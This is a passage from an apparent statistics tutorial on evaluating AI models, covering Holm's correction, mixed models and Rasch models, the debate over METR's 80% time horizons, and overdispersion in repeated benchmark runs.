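The thresholds can safely loosen because each rejection leaves fewer comparisons that could still be false alarms. Suppose k of the comparisons have no true difference. When Holm's procedure reaches the first of these, at least k comparisons remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k p-values falls that low is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%, however the tests are correlated.

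The number of comparisons to correct for depends on the question the analyst set out to answer. A single planned test of a new release against its predecessor needs no correction. With ten releases, an analyst who reports the gap between every consecutive pair should correct for nine tests, and one who searches all the pairs for the most striking gap should correct for 45.

*evalci* compares published MMLU scores for nine models from several developers, from Llama 3 8B at 69.4% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9%. It ranks the models by score rather than release date. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those gaps were 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points, on a test of 14,042 questions.

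This is weaker evidence of ties than it may seem. Results for individual questions weren't public, so the analysis rebuilt them from the overall scores and used unpaired tests. According to the paper, three is therefore an upper bound on the number of ties. All three gaps had a corrected p-value of 0.065, just above the cut-off, and their uncorrected p-values are between about 0.02 and 0.03 by the ordinary unpaired formula. If pairing narrowed the intervals by the 30% that Wang's rule suggests, all three gaps would be significant after Holm's correction. In Mandujano Reyes's MMLU-Pro data, which did include results for each question, correction reduced the number of significant differences from five to three.

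### Undetected gains and unimportant gains

B's paired interval just includes zero, so by the usual convention its gain is not significant. B may still be better than A, because the interval also includes a gain of 12 points and is centred on 6. If A had failed one of the 14 items that it alone solved, the interval would have run from 0.4 to 12.6 and the gain would have been significant.

*MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests language models for use in public transport kiosks, shows how much the conclusion can depend on the number of test cases. Extra training appeared to lower one model's score by about a point. On 238 cases, the difference was −0.94 points, with an interval from −2.26 to 0.39. On the full set of 955, it was −1.09 points, with an interval from −1.82 to −0.38. The two estimates are similar, but only the second interval excludes zero.

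To show that two releases are about equally good, an evaluator needs an interval that excludes any difference large enough to matter. In *MetroLLM-Bench*, a small specially trained model differed from GPT-5.4 by 0.01 points on the main score, with an interval from −0.93 to 0.94. If a difference of less than one point doesn't matter for a kiosk, the two models are equivalent on that score.

A statistically significant gain can also be too small to matter. Wang imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another a 61% chance. With enough runs per question, this difference becomes significant, as would any consistent difference. Evaluators therefore need to decide separately how large a gain must be to matter, preferably before they see the results.

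METR wrote in its January note that it sees little point in asking whether a model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best. It estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the estimated gain was 18%, far too small to distinguish with a range that wide. METR was assessing whether the new model might pose serious risks, such as by automating AI research, and the answer depended little on whether the extra 25 minutes were real. It judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

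## How does a mixed model separate item difficulty from ability?

Comparing releases A and B item by item subtracts out the items' difficulty, which works well when both were tested on the same items. A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) instead estimates the difficulty of the items, so a single fit can cover any number of releases, families and runs.

### The formula, term by term

The smallest useful version has two terms. For release r and item i,

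log-odds of success = θᵣ + bᵢ

θᵣ is the release effect, which is fixed, and bᵢ is the item effect, which is random. bᵢ is positive for easy items and negative for hard ones, and it follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation, σ, that the analyst estimates. Because the item effects are centred on zero, θᵣ is the release's log-odds on an item of average difficulty.

One run per item by a single release couldn't separate the two terms. B's 58% might come from 200 items that each have a 58% chance of success, or from 116 certain successes and 84 certain failures. Comparing B with a second release, A, helps distinguish these cases. If all items were equally hard, A and B would get the same result on about 101 of the 200 by chance. They agree on 160, so the items must differ a lot in difficulty. Fitting the two-term GLMM to these results gives θ = 0.20 for A, θ = 0.82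 for B and σ = 3.7.

Real tests usually need more terms. The usual software is lme4, a package for the statistical language R, which Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, describe. In its notation, a fuller version is

`success ~ 0 + release + (1 | family) + (1 | item) + (1 | item:release)`

The tilde means "depends on". Each bracket is a random effect, in which the 1 stands for a shift up or down in the log-odds and the bar means "separately for each". Here is the formula applied to B on one invented item:

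| Term | Meaning | Value for B |
|---|---|---|
| `0 + release` | B's log-odds on an average item | 0.8 |
| `(1 \| family)` | This family is harder than most | −0.5 |
| `(1 \| item)` | This item is easy for its family | 1.2 |
| `(1 \| item:release)` | B does worse on this item than its ability suggests | −0.4 |
| Total | Log-odds of success, equal to a 75% chance | 1.1 |

The zero makes lme4 estimate a separate value for every release instead of measuring the others against the first. The formula requires every item to have a unique label. If item numbers restart at one in each family, the analyst can write `(1 | family/item)`, which lme4 expands into a family term and a term for items within families.

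Repeated runs need no term of their own, because they enter as extra rows and the GLMM already treats each run as a weighted coin toss. But they make the last term important. Without it, the model treats six runs by B on an item as six independent pieces of evidence about B's ability, even though all six share whatever makes that item unusually easy or hard for B. With only one run per item and release, the analyst can't in practice tell this effect from luck, so they have to leave the term out.

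Leaving out the question term is a different mistake, which makes comparisons between models less precise. Mandujano Reyes first fitted the MMLU-Pro results with a random effect for subject area alone. The standard error of the gap between two models was 1.57 points, about what an unpaired test gives. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, close to the paired figure of 1.28. A subject that is hard for every model lowers all their scores together, so accounting for subject does little to make the estimated gap more precise. The question term helps because it accounts for the difficulty of each question both models answered, as a paired test does.

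That analysis used a linear mixed model, which treats the zeros and ones as ordinary numbers. The lme4 function `glmer()` fits the log-odds version. Older published code often uses `lmer()` for this, which no longer works, as lme4 developer Ben Bolker explained in a mailing-list thread started by Simon (2020), *Multi-level Rasch Model Per Douglas Bates' paper*.

### Partial pooling

Treating item effects as draws from a shared distribution changes the estimate for each item. Suppose a release succeeds half the time on an average item (θ = 0), and that σ is 1.5. It attempts five items different numbers of times:

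| Successes | Raw success rate | Estimate from the GLMM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 75% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 75% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 79% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 98% |

Statisticians call this partial pooling. With no pooling, each item's estimate would be its raw rate, and with complete pooling, every item would get 50%. The GLMM picks the item effect that maximises the probability of the observed runs multiplied by the height of the normal curve at that effect. Two successes are weak evidence, so the curve pulls the estimate well back towards the average, but after 100 runs the curve has little influence.

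The spread σ, which is estimated from the data, determines how strong the pull is. If items differed very little, with σ = 0.3, two successes out of two would give an estimate of 52%. With σ = 3.7, the value from our 200-item test, the same two successes would give 91%.

An analyst can pool larger units in the same way. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, pools information across whole domains, so that a low score on one reasoning benchmark informs the estimate for another. This makes the estimates more stable when each benchmark has few items.

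Pooling the releases is riskier when the purpose is to track progress. If θ were a random effect too, the estimate for a release far above the others would shrink towards the average, and a real jump in ability would look smaller than it was. Fixed release effects avoid this shrinkage, which is slight when a release has thousands of runs but can be large when it has a few dozen.

### What the estimated variances are good for

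Fitting a GLMM gives a standard deviation for each random effect. For example, these might be 1.0 for families, 1.5 for items within families and 0.5 for the item-by-release effect.

Squaring the first two standard deviations gives variances of 1 for families and 2.25 for items within a family. Families therefore account for 1/3.25, or 31%, of the variation in difficulty, and the difficulties of two items from the same family have a correlation of 0.31. If the family share were close to one, writing more items for existing families would add almost no information, and the evaluator would do better to write new families.

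The item-by-release effect shows how evenly a release's advantage is spread across items. Suppose B leads A by 0.62 on the average item. The gap on a particular item also includes a random shift for each release, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gap has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. B's true chance of success would then be lower than A's on about 19% of items. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, make the general point that a fixed effect describes the average item, so a significant one doesn't show that the effect holds for every item.

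The same number limits how much reruns can improve precision. With 200 items, the standard error of B's average lead can't fall below 0.71/√200 = 0.05, regardless of the number of reruns. Only adding items can lower this minimum, which would be 0.2 if the item-by-release standard deviation were 2.

These standard deviations are estimates, and a standard deviation estimated from eight families is very rough, for the same reason that a bootstrap over eight families is.

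### Words as a sample

Psycholinguists faced the problem of sampled items decades before AI evaluators did. A typical experiment might show 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 50 students and find that verbs take longer to recognise. Researchers treated the students as a sample of people but the words as the whole language. Their results held only for those 40 words, but they published claims about nouns and verbs in general. Herbert Clark criticised this practice in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Evaluators make the same error when they report accuracy on a benchmark's items as if it were accuracy on all items of that kind.

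Clark proposed a test statistic that allowed for variation among both people and words. According to Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, researchers considered it too conservative and adopted a looser standard, accepting a result if it was significant both in a test on averages for each person and in a test on averages for each word. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that in extreme cases the false-positive rate of such tests was at least ten times the intended rate.

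Baayen and colleagues offered the mixed model as a replacement, using software that could handle crossed random effects for people and words. They explained it with invented reaction times. In one example, a person takes 475 milliseconds to respond to a word shown shortly after another word. That time is the sum of a mean of 522.2 for long delays, −19 for the short delay, −28.3 for an easy word, −26.2 for a fast person, 11 because the delay matters less to this person, and 15.4 of noise.

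In one of their simulations, the standard deviation was 40 for words, 80 for people and 50 for noise. A statistical model with random effects for both words and people estimated these values as 39, 77 and 50. When they left out the random effect for words, the estimate for people stayed at 77, but the noise estimate rose to 62 and predictors with no real effect came out significant far too often. This happened because the analysis treated the variation among words as independent noise.

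### How many random effects to include

Psycholinguists now largely agree that a model should include a shift for each person and each word, but they still disagree about including effects that vary, such as a delay that affects some people less than others. Statisticians call these varying effects random slopes, and the item-by-release effect plays the same role in an AI test.

Barr and colleagues illustrate the issue with a cat food example, in which the cats correspond to the items in an AI test and the recipes to the model releases. A manufacturer feeds two recipes to seven cats over 28 days, for a total of 56 meals, and the cats eat an average of 93 grams of one and 107 grams of the other. Some cats eat more than others whatever the recipe, which the model can account for with a random shift for each cat. Some may also simply prefer the second recipe, and only a random slope accounts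 for that. Without the slope, the analysis treats eight meals eaten by one cat with a strong preference as eight pieces of independent evidence.

They therefore recommend the "maximal" structure, which includes every random effect the experiment's design allows. In their simulations, leaving out slopes that existed could produce "catastrophically high" false-positive rates, while including slopes that didn't exist did little harm.

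Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, think the cost is substantial. They simulated 50 people responding to 20 items under two conditions and repeated this 10,000 times. No person or item had an unusual response to the condition, so the slopes were unnecessary:

| Random effects included | False positives | Real differences detected |
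|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |
| Maximal structure | 3.0% | 36.4% |

The maximal analysis missed about a fifth of the differences that the simpler one detected. Most of this loss occurs because the maximal test's actual false-positive rate is lower than its nominal rate. If an analyst set the simpler test's false-positive rate to 3%, it would detect about 37% of real differences, nearly the same as the maximal test. Matuschek and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers who want more protection against false positives openly choose a stricter threshold.

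They instead start with the maximal structure and remove terms until a removal makes the fit significantly worse. They set the significance threshold at 20%, which errs towards keeping terms. In a second simulation, they gradually increased the true variation in the slopes. When this variation was small, the procedure detected more real differences than the maximal structure did, with a similar false-positive rate, and it nearly always kept the maximal structure when the variation was large.

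For AI releases, the item-by-release effect can take a full or a simple form. The full form, `(0 + release | item)`, gives each release its own spread and each pair of releases its own correlation. With ten releases, that means estimating 55 quantities. The simple form, `(1 | item:release)`, used in the formula above, adds only one. When a test has repeated runs, this term seems worth keeping even if its estimate is small, because it guards against falsely concluding that one release beats another, which is usually the claim being tested.

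### The Rasch model

The two-term GLMM has the same equation as the Rasch model, which was developed separately in educational testing and is the simplest statistical model in item response theory (IRT). In the Rasch model, the log-odds that a person answers an item correctly equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. In the GLMM, releases take the place of people, and bᵢ is the negative of the item's difficulty.

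De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011), in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*, distinguish four Rasch models, since people and items can each be fixed or random. Exam boards usually have thousands of students and a set list of questions, so they treat people as random and items as fixed. An evaluator with a few named releases and a sample of items wants the releases fixed and the items random, which De Boeck and colleagues write as `-1 + id + (1 | item)`. The −1 has the same effect as the zero used earlier.

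If model and item effects are both fixed, with each item's effect unrestricted, the resulting estimates are wrong even in very large samples. In the 200-item test, the 160 items on which A and B agree drop out, because an infinitely positive or negative item effect fits them perfectly. On each of the other 40, the best-fitting item effect puts B's log-odds at half the gap above zero and A's at half the gap below. B won 26 of those 40, so half the gap is ln(26/14) = 0.62 and the estimated gap is 1.24, twice the correct value of 0.62. Adding more items wouldn't remove the doubling, because each new item adds another unknown effect.

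A mixed model can also account for families of related items. In *Estimating the Multilevel Rasch Model*, Doran, Bates and colleagues add random effects for items that share a reading passage or a topic. Standard Rasch fitting assumes these items are unrelated.

The two-parameter model, a common extension of the Rasch model, gives each item a discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong test takers from weak ones, and multiplies ability by it. A GLMM can only add its unknown effects together, so the two-parameter model is not a GLMM and needs other software.

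Another extension predicts an item's difficulty from its properties, as METR does with human completion time. De Boeck and colleagues warn that data almost always reject the original form of this idea because it assumes the properties explain difficulty perfectly. They recommend adding a random item effect for the difficulty the properties don't explain. METR's curve has no such term, so it treats two tasks that take humans an hour as equally hard.

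### Fitting the statistical model

To fit a GLMM by maximum likelihood, software looks for the release effects and spreads that make the observed results most probable. The difficulty is that nobody observes the item effects. For any trial values of θ and σ, the software has to average over every item effect that might have produced the results. The probability that B solves an item and A doesn't is

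∫ (1 − p_A(b)) × p_B(b) × f(b) db

where p_A(b) and p_B(b) are the two releases' chances on an item with effect b, and f is the normal curve with standard deviation σ. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of one such integral for each item. The integrals have no exact formula, and software handles them in three main ways.

The Laplace approximation, which lme4 uses by default, finds the peak of the curve inside the integral and replaces the curve with a bell curve that has the same height and curvature at the peak. This is fast because the area under a bell curve has a simple formula. It works well when each item has many results, because the true curve is then close to a bell curve, but it is less accurate with only two results per item. At the fitted values for A and B, the exact value of the integral above is 0.130, and the Laplace approximation gives 0.120.

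Quadrature takes a weighted sum of the curve's height at several points. Using more points brings the result as close to the exact answer as the analyst likes. The amount of computation grows quickly when random effects overlap, since ten points for each of three linked effects means 1,000 combinations. lme4 offers quadrature only for a single, simple random effect.

Bayesian sampling avoids computing the integrals. The analyst chooses a prior distribution for every unknown, including the spreads, and the software draws thousands of combinations of release effects, item effects and spreads in proportion to how plausible they are given the data. The analyst can then read an interval for any quantity of interest, such as the gap between two releases, directly from the draws. Luettgau and colleagues favour this method, particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It takes more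 work because the analyst has to check that the sampler has converged. With few families, the prior can also noticeably affect the answer.

In small or weakly clustered datasets, maximum likelihood can wrongly estimate a spread at exactly zero, and the error is easy to miss. Mandujano Reyes found that lme4 could do this with simulated data that contained clusters. The rest of the analysis, including the standard errors, then assumes there are no families. Anyone who reports a GLMM should therefore check the estimated spreads as well as the release effects.

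### Two correct answers for one gap

The overall scores have log-odds of 0.08 for A and 0.32 for B, a gap of 0.24. The GLMM estimates a gap of 0.62, and neither figure is a mistake.

The larger one can be checked by hand. For an item with effect b, the odds of success are e^(θ_A + b) for A and e^(θ_B + b) for B. The chance that B alone succeeds, divided by the chance that A alone succeeds, equals B's odds divided by A's. The item effect b cancels, leaving e^(θ_B − θ_A) for every item. B alone solved 26 items and A alone solved 14, so the estimate of θ_B − θ_A is ln(26/14) = 0.62. Its standard error is √(1/26 + 1/14) = 0.33, which gives a 95% interval from −0.03 to 1.27. Like the paired interval for the scores, this interval only just includes zero.

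The smaller figure comes from averaging the chances of success before converting them to log-odds:

| Items | A succeeds | B succeeds | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation harder than average | 3.0% | 5.4% | 0.62 |
| Average difficulty | 55.1% | 69.5% | 0.62 |
| One standard deviation easier than average | 98.0% | 98.9% | 0.62 |
| All items together | 52% | 58% | 0.24 |

B's odds of success are 1.86 times A's on each kind of item. But most items in this test are so easy or so hard that the higher odds hardly change the success rate. The average gain across all items is therefore smaller than the gain on items of medium difficulty.

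Statisticians call 0.62 the conditional effect, because it compares the releases on the same item, and 0.24 the marginal effect, because it averages over items. A common approximation links them:

marginal gap ≈ conditional gap / √(1 + 0.35σ²)

With σ = 3.7, the conditional gap of 0.62 shrinks to an estimated 0.26, slightly above the true 0.24. With σ = 1, it would shrink only to 0.53.

The marginal effect is suited to predicting how often a release will succeed on a random item of this kind. The conditional effect is better for tracking ability across tests because, if the GLMM describes the items reasonably well, it doesn't depend on how widely their difficulties vary. Confusing the two can give a misleading estimate of accuracy. Converting B's θ of 0.82 directly into a probability gives 69.5%, its chance of success on an item of average difficulty, but its generalised accuracy is about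 58%. To get generalised accuracy from a GLMM, the analyst has to average the logistic curve over the distribution of item effects.

### The dispute over METR's 80% horizons

This distinction was central to a disagreement about METR's time horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with a Bayesian version of the two-parameter model. In this version, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes, and each task also has a random effect. These random effects were large. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard for AI models as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

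An 80% horizon can then mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a release succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The two are equal at 50%, where unusually hard and unusually easy tasks balance out. At 80%, the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, because an already high success rate has little room to rise. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was reporting something like the typical horizon and overstating 80% horizons roughly tenfold.

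In the comments, a METR researcher replied that the method is closer to the marginal kind. METR fits each curve to all runs on all tasks, with no task effect, so the results near one hour already mix easy and hard one-hour tasks. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed. He argued that an analyst who estimates task effects has to average over them afterwards, while the shape of a curve fitted without them already reflects the variation between tasks.

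The reply is right about the direction. METR's slope is shallow for the same reason that the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.62 to 0.24 when all the items are pooled. A shallower slope means a shorter 80% horizon. Moss accepted that it was wrong to say METR's approach measures the typical effect, but doubted that a curve could capture the marginal effect without explicit averaging. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* still contains the original claim in its main text.

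That leaves a large gap between 15 minutes and 0.8 minutes, which the spread in difficulty doesn't seem big enough to explain. If every task had the same discrimination and the random effects were normally distributed, a spread of 4.7 times could shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of about 3.7 at most, but Moss's two figures differ by a factor of 26. Much of the rest may come from letting discrimination vary between tasks. Even a very able release succeeds only a little more than 50% of the time on a task with low discrimination, so a few such tasks can keep the average below 80% until the tasks become extremely short.

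Barry's own Bayesian analysis also averages over tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the difference from Moss came from the human completion times. Many are researchers' estimates, including about 25 of the 30 longest, and Moss's single random effect counts errors in those estimates as real variation in difficulty. Barry calculated the horizons using only tasks that people had completed.

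METR has since tried other ways of fitting its results, including a rolling average of success rates on tasks of similar length, which needs no assumption about task effects. For recent models, it found that reasonable alternatives could as much as double the 80% horizon. It also thinks that errors in the task lengths bias its 80% figures downwards, perhaps by about a fifth. Both points make a tenfold overstatement unlikely, but the 80% horizon is still uncertain by a factor of about two, even before sampling error.

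## How well do mixed models work on real AI evaluations?

The dispute over METR's 80% horizons shows how much a GLMM's results can depend on its assumptions about the tasks. AI 800-3, the NIST report by Keller and colleagues that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy, compares GLMMs with simpler methods on more ordinary data, both simulated and from 22 models.

### The NIST experiments

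The real results came from three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which poses MMLU questions in many languages. One method took the simple average over questions, with the standard deviation divided by √n as its standard error. Another, which NIST calls regression-free, also averages scores but uses several runs per question and a separate formula for each kind of accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the 95% intervals compared as follows:

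| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Regression-free | Valid and narrower | Narrower |
| GLMM | Not compared | Narrowest |

All the methods gave similar accuracy estimates. The simulation results were consistent with this. In the simulations, the GLMM correctly estimated generalised accuracy and used the data more efficiently.

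The GLMM gets its extra precision by assuming that item difficulties follow a normal curve, whereas a plain average relies only on the sampled items. Suppose a release has a generalised accuracy of 50%, difficulties have a standard deviation of 3.7 in log-odds, as in the invented test, and the analyst has run each of 200 items often enough to know the release's log-odds on it exactly. The standard error is then 2.8 points for the plain average and 2.5 for the GLMM. Even if difficulties varied enormously, the GLMM's standard error would be only about 20% smaller. The extra precision is useful, but an evaluator who distrusts the normal curve loses fairly little by using the average. NIST itself claims the gain only for GLMMs that are "well specified".

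A GLMM also helps evaluators understand the test by splitting the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The Penguins questions differed more from one another, but the models were more consistent on each one. In the extreme case, a model would always succeed on 83% of the Penguins questions and always fail the rest, but would have an 83% chance of success on every Formal Fallacies question. Extra runs would then make the Formal Fallacies score more precise, whereas the Penguins score would need extra questions.

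Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond had especially high estimated difficulty for the 22 models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. NIST suggests that people and AI models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

### HiBayES and the t-test

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES, their Bayesian framework, by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in two domains. The coding domain has 1,257 items from the benchmarks MBPP and DS-1000, and the reasoning domain has 6,768 from BoolQ and RACE-H. They used one run per item. Their statistical model gives each domain its own log-odds of success and treats the two values as draws from a shared normal distribution. The model includes no effects for individual items or benchmarks.

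The fit gives an accuracy of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%). A t-test, the standard way to compare two averages, also gives very strong evidence of a difference (t = 27.3).

An unpaired t-test is appropriate for comparing the coding and reasoning results, because a coding problem has no natural partner among the reasoning questions. Luettgau and colleagues argue that the t-test is unsuitable because it needs the same number of results in each domain, which would force them to discard reasoning results or pad the coding ones. Only a paired t-test has that requirement; an unpaired one accepts samples of any size. Conventional 95% intervals would also be almost the same as the Bayesian ones, running from 44% to 50% for coding and from 83% to 85% for reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional error bars are much narrower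 than the Bayesian intervals, but the error bars in their comparison extend only one standard error each way.

The two approaches do differ on Claude's overall score. The average of all 8,025 results is 78%, which is weighted towards reasoning because most items test it. The HiBayES estimate is about two thirds, midway between the scores for the two domains. This amounts to weighting the domains equally, which an analyst can also do by averaging their scores.

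With thousands of results, the methods were bound to give similar answers. The argument for HiBayES is stronger for small samples, which are common when each run is expensive. Luettgau and colleagues had only ten runs per task for GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. However, the prior also has more influence when samples are small. The prior in the Claude example treats a standard deviation between domains above 0.2 log-odds as unlikely, yet coding and reasoning were 1.8 apart. The sample was large enough to outweigh this assumption. If each domain had only 20 items and success rates were unchanged, the prior would shrink the estimated gap from 37 percentage points to a few. Partial pooling does not protect against this error, so anyone applying the method to a small test should check how much the answer changes under a wider prior.

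HiBayES also includes a rule that two models are equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is easier to satisfy with less data. A release that solved 5 of 10 items would have an interval from about 24% to 76%, which contains release B's interval of 51% to 65%, so the rule would call the two equivalent even though ten items can't show that they are equally good.

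### Which MMLU-Pro rankings held up

A difference of 37 points is easy to detect with any method. Mandujano Reyes deliberately chose six small open models whose MMLU-Pro scores were close together, so that the choice of method could matter. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before any correction for multiple comparisons:

| Higher-scoring model | Lower-scoring model | Gap in points | p-value, paired test | p-value, mixed model |
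|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With the paired tests, the last two differences are not significant after correction. Only the second row compares successive releases of the same model, and that improvement is significant with either method.

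Under the mixed model with a Bonferroni correction, the third difference is also not significant, because its p-value of 0.0034 is just above the threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes takes this as a sign of how sensitive a borderline ranking is to the choice between two sound procedures. The choice of correction matters just as much. Holm's procedure would compare the third-smallest p-value with 0.05/13, or 0.0038, so the same three differences would be significant under the mixed model as under the paired tests.

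The first mixed model had no random effect for the question, which also weakened the overall test of whether the six models differ. The test's p-value was 0.009 with random effects for subject areas alone and 0.0005 with questions included. An earlier draft treated the resulting disagreement with the paired tests as one between two equally defensible analyses. Mandujano Reyes now offers a way to spot the mistake. If the random effects are sizeable but the standard error of a gap is still close to the unpaired one, the statistical model probably lacks the term that matches up results on the same question.

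The correct version still assumes that all pairs of models are equally similar, so it gives every gap a standard error of 1.30 points. The paired tests, which make no such assumption, give standard errors from 1.13 to 1.40. The smallest is for the gap between Yi-6B and Yi-6B-Chat, two closely related models that tend to get the same questions right. Successive releases from one developer may be similarly close. If so, a mixed model fitted to models from many developers would give intervals that are too wide for the gaps between those releases.

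### Runs that agree too often

In practice, repeated runs of a model on the same question agree more often than a basic GLMM predicts. The MMLU-Pro data could not show this because they had only one answer per model and question. A basic GLMM assumes that runs are independent, so six runs that each have an 80% chance of success should all have the same result only 26% of the time. Statisticians call the extra agreement overdispersion, because the number of successes in each set of six is more spread out than it would be if runs were independent, with too many sets of zero or six.

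In METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. The expected figure comes from a curve that predicts success from human completion time alone. Part of the excess therefore reflects tasks that are unusually easy or hard for their length, which a GLMM with item effects would capture. The rest is specific to a model and a task, such as when one model happens to be good at using a software library that the task requires.

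Unanimous runs are common elsewhere too. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which studies how AI edits program files, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 81.9% of combinations of task and experimental condition. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests AI agents on programming tasks in a game engine, this happened in 54.7% of 1,092 combinations of model and task.

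The usual remedy is the beta-binomial distribution. Let p be the chance of success implied by the release's ability and the item's difficulty. Each pair of release and item then draws its own chance of success, q, from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

q ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ), where φ = (1 − ρ)/ρ

All runs by that release on that item share the same q. The parameter ρ is the correlation between two such runs, given p. When ρ is close to zero, q is always close to p, and when ρ is close to one, q is nearly always close to 0 or 1. For K runs, the variance of the number of successes is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times the coin-toss value, the same multiplier that applied to items in families. With p = 0.8 and six runs, this gives:

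| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Chance that all six runs agree | Independent runs with the same information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 86% | 1.2 |

Ignoring a correlation of 0.5 would make the standard error from the runs too small by a factor of 1.9. The item-by-release effect in a GLMM serves much the same purpose as the beta-binomial, but it uses a normal distribution on the log-odds scale instead of a beta distribution on the probability scale.

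In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper, Buran and Čadek added the beta-binomial to a Bayesian Rasch model. They applied it to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark on which AI agents use software tools. The new model fitted both sets of results markedly better than the ordinary version. The ranking of the AI systems hardly changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of at least 0.995), but standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

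The stable rankings are unsurprising. If every release has the same number of runs on every item, the ordinary Rasch model always ranks releases by their total number of successes. In its likelihood, each release's ability multiplies that release's total, and the rest of the formula has the same form for every release. The beta-binomial can therefore change the ranking only by departing from the raw scores, which there is little reason to expect. An evaluator could rank releases without a statistical model, but would need the larger error bars to tell whether two neighbours in the ranking really differ.

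*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws, compared statistical models by the log-probability that each assigned to results not used to fit them. The beta-binomial Rasch model, which accounts for correlation between runs, scored 155 points higher than the ordinary Rasch model, with a standard error of 21. The two-parameter model, the usual extension of the Rasch model, gives each flaw its own discrimination, but this brought no improvement.

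Wang found that a beta curve also describes the spread of success rates across a whole benchmark quite well. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fitted one to each of 16 models, using five runs on each of 99 programming problems. Both parameters of the fitted curves were far below one, so success rates clustered near 0% and 100%. When a single curve is too simple, an analyst can combine several. With five trials per task, the mixture of beta curves in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) closely matched reference results from 80 trials.

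Distances between releases are hard to measure when every run on an item gives the same result. If every run succeeds, the model's fit keeps improving as the item's estimated difficulty falls, without limit. In *OpenGameEval*, only the prior keeps the estimated difficulties finite, so the scale depends on the prior but the order of the models does not. *OpenGameEval* therefore relies on rankings. Rankings are of little use for measuring the speed of progress, which requires knowing how far apart the releases are.

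### Objections to item response theory

School exams typically have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, whereas AI evaluations often have a few dozen models and thousands of questions. Many of the models are also variants of one another. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether item response theory (IRT) still works with data like this. They took item characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated results under three IRT models, so they had true values to check the estimates against. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they compared four estimation methods: maximum likelihood, Bayesian sampling, variational inference (a faster approximation to Bayesian sampling), and a neural network.

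The older methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Those that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Neither kind of method is therefore well suited to evaluating a few models on a large benchmark.

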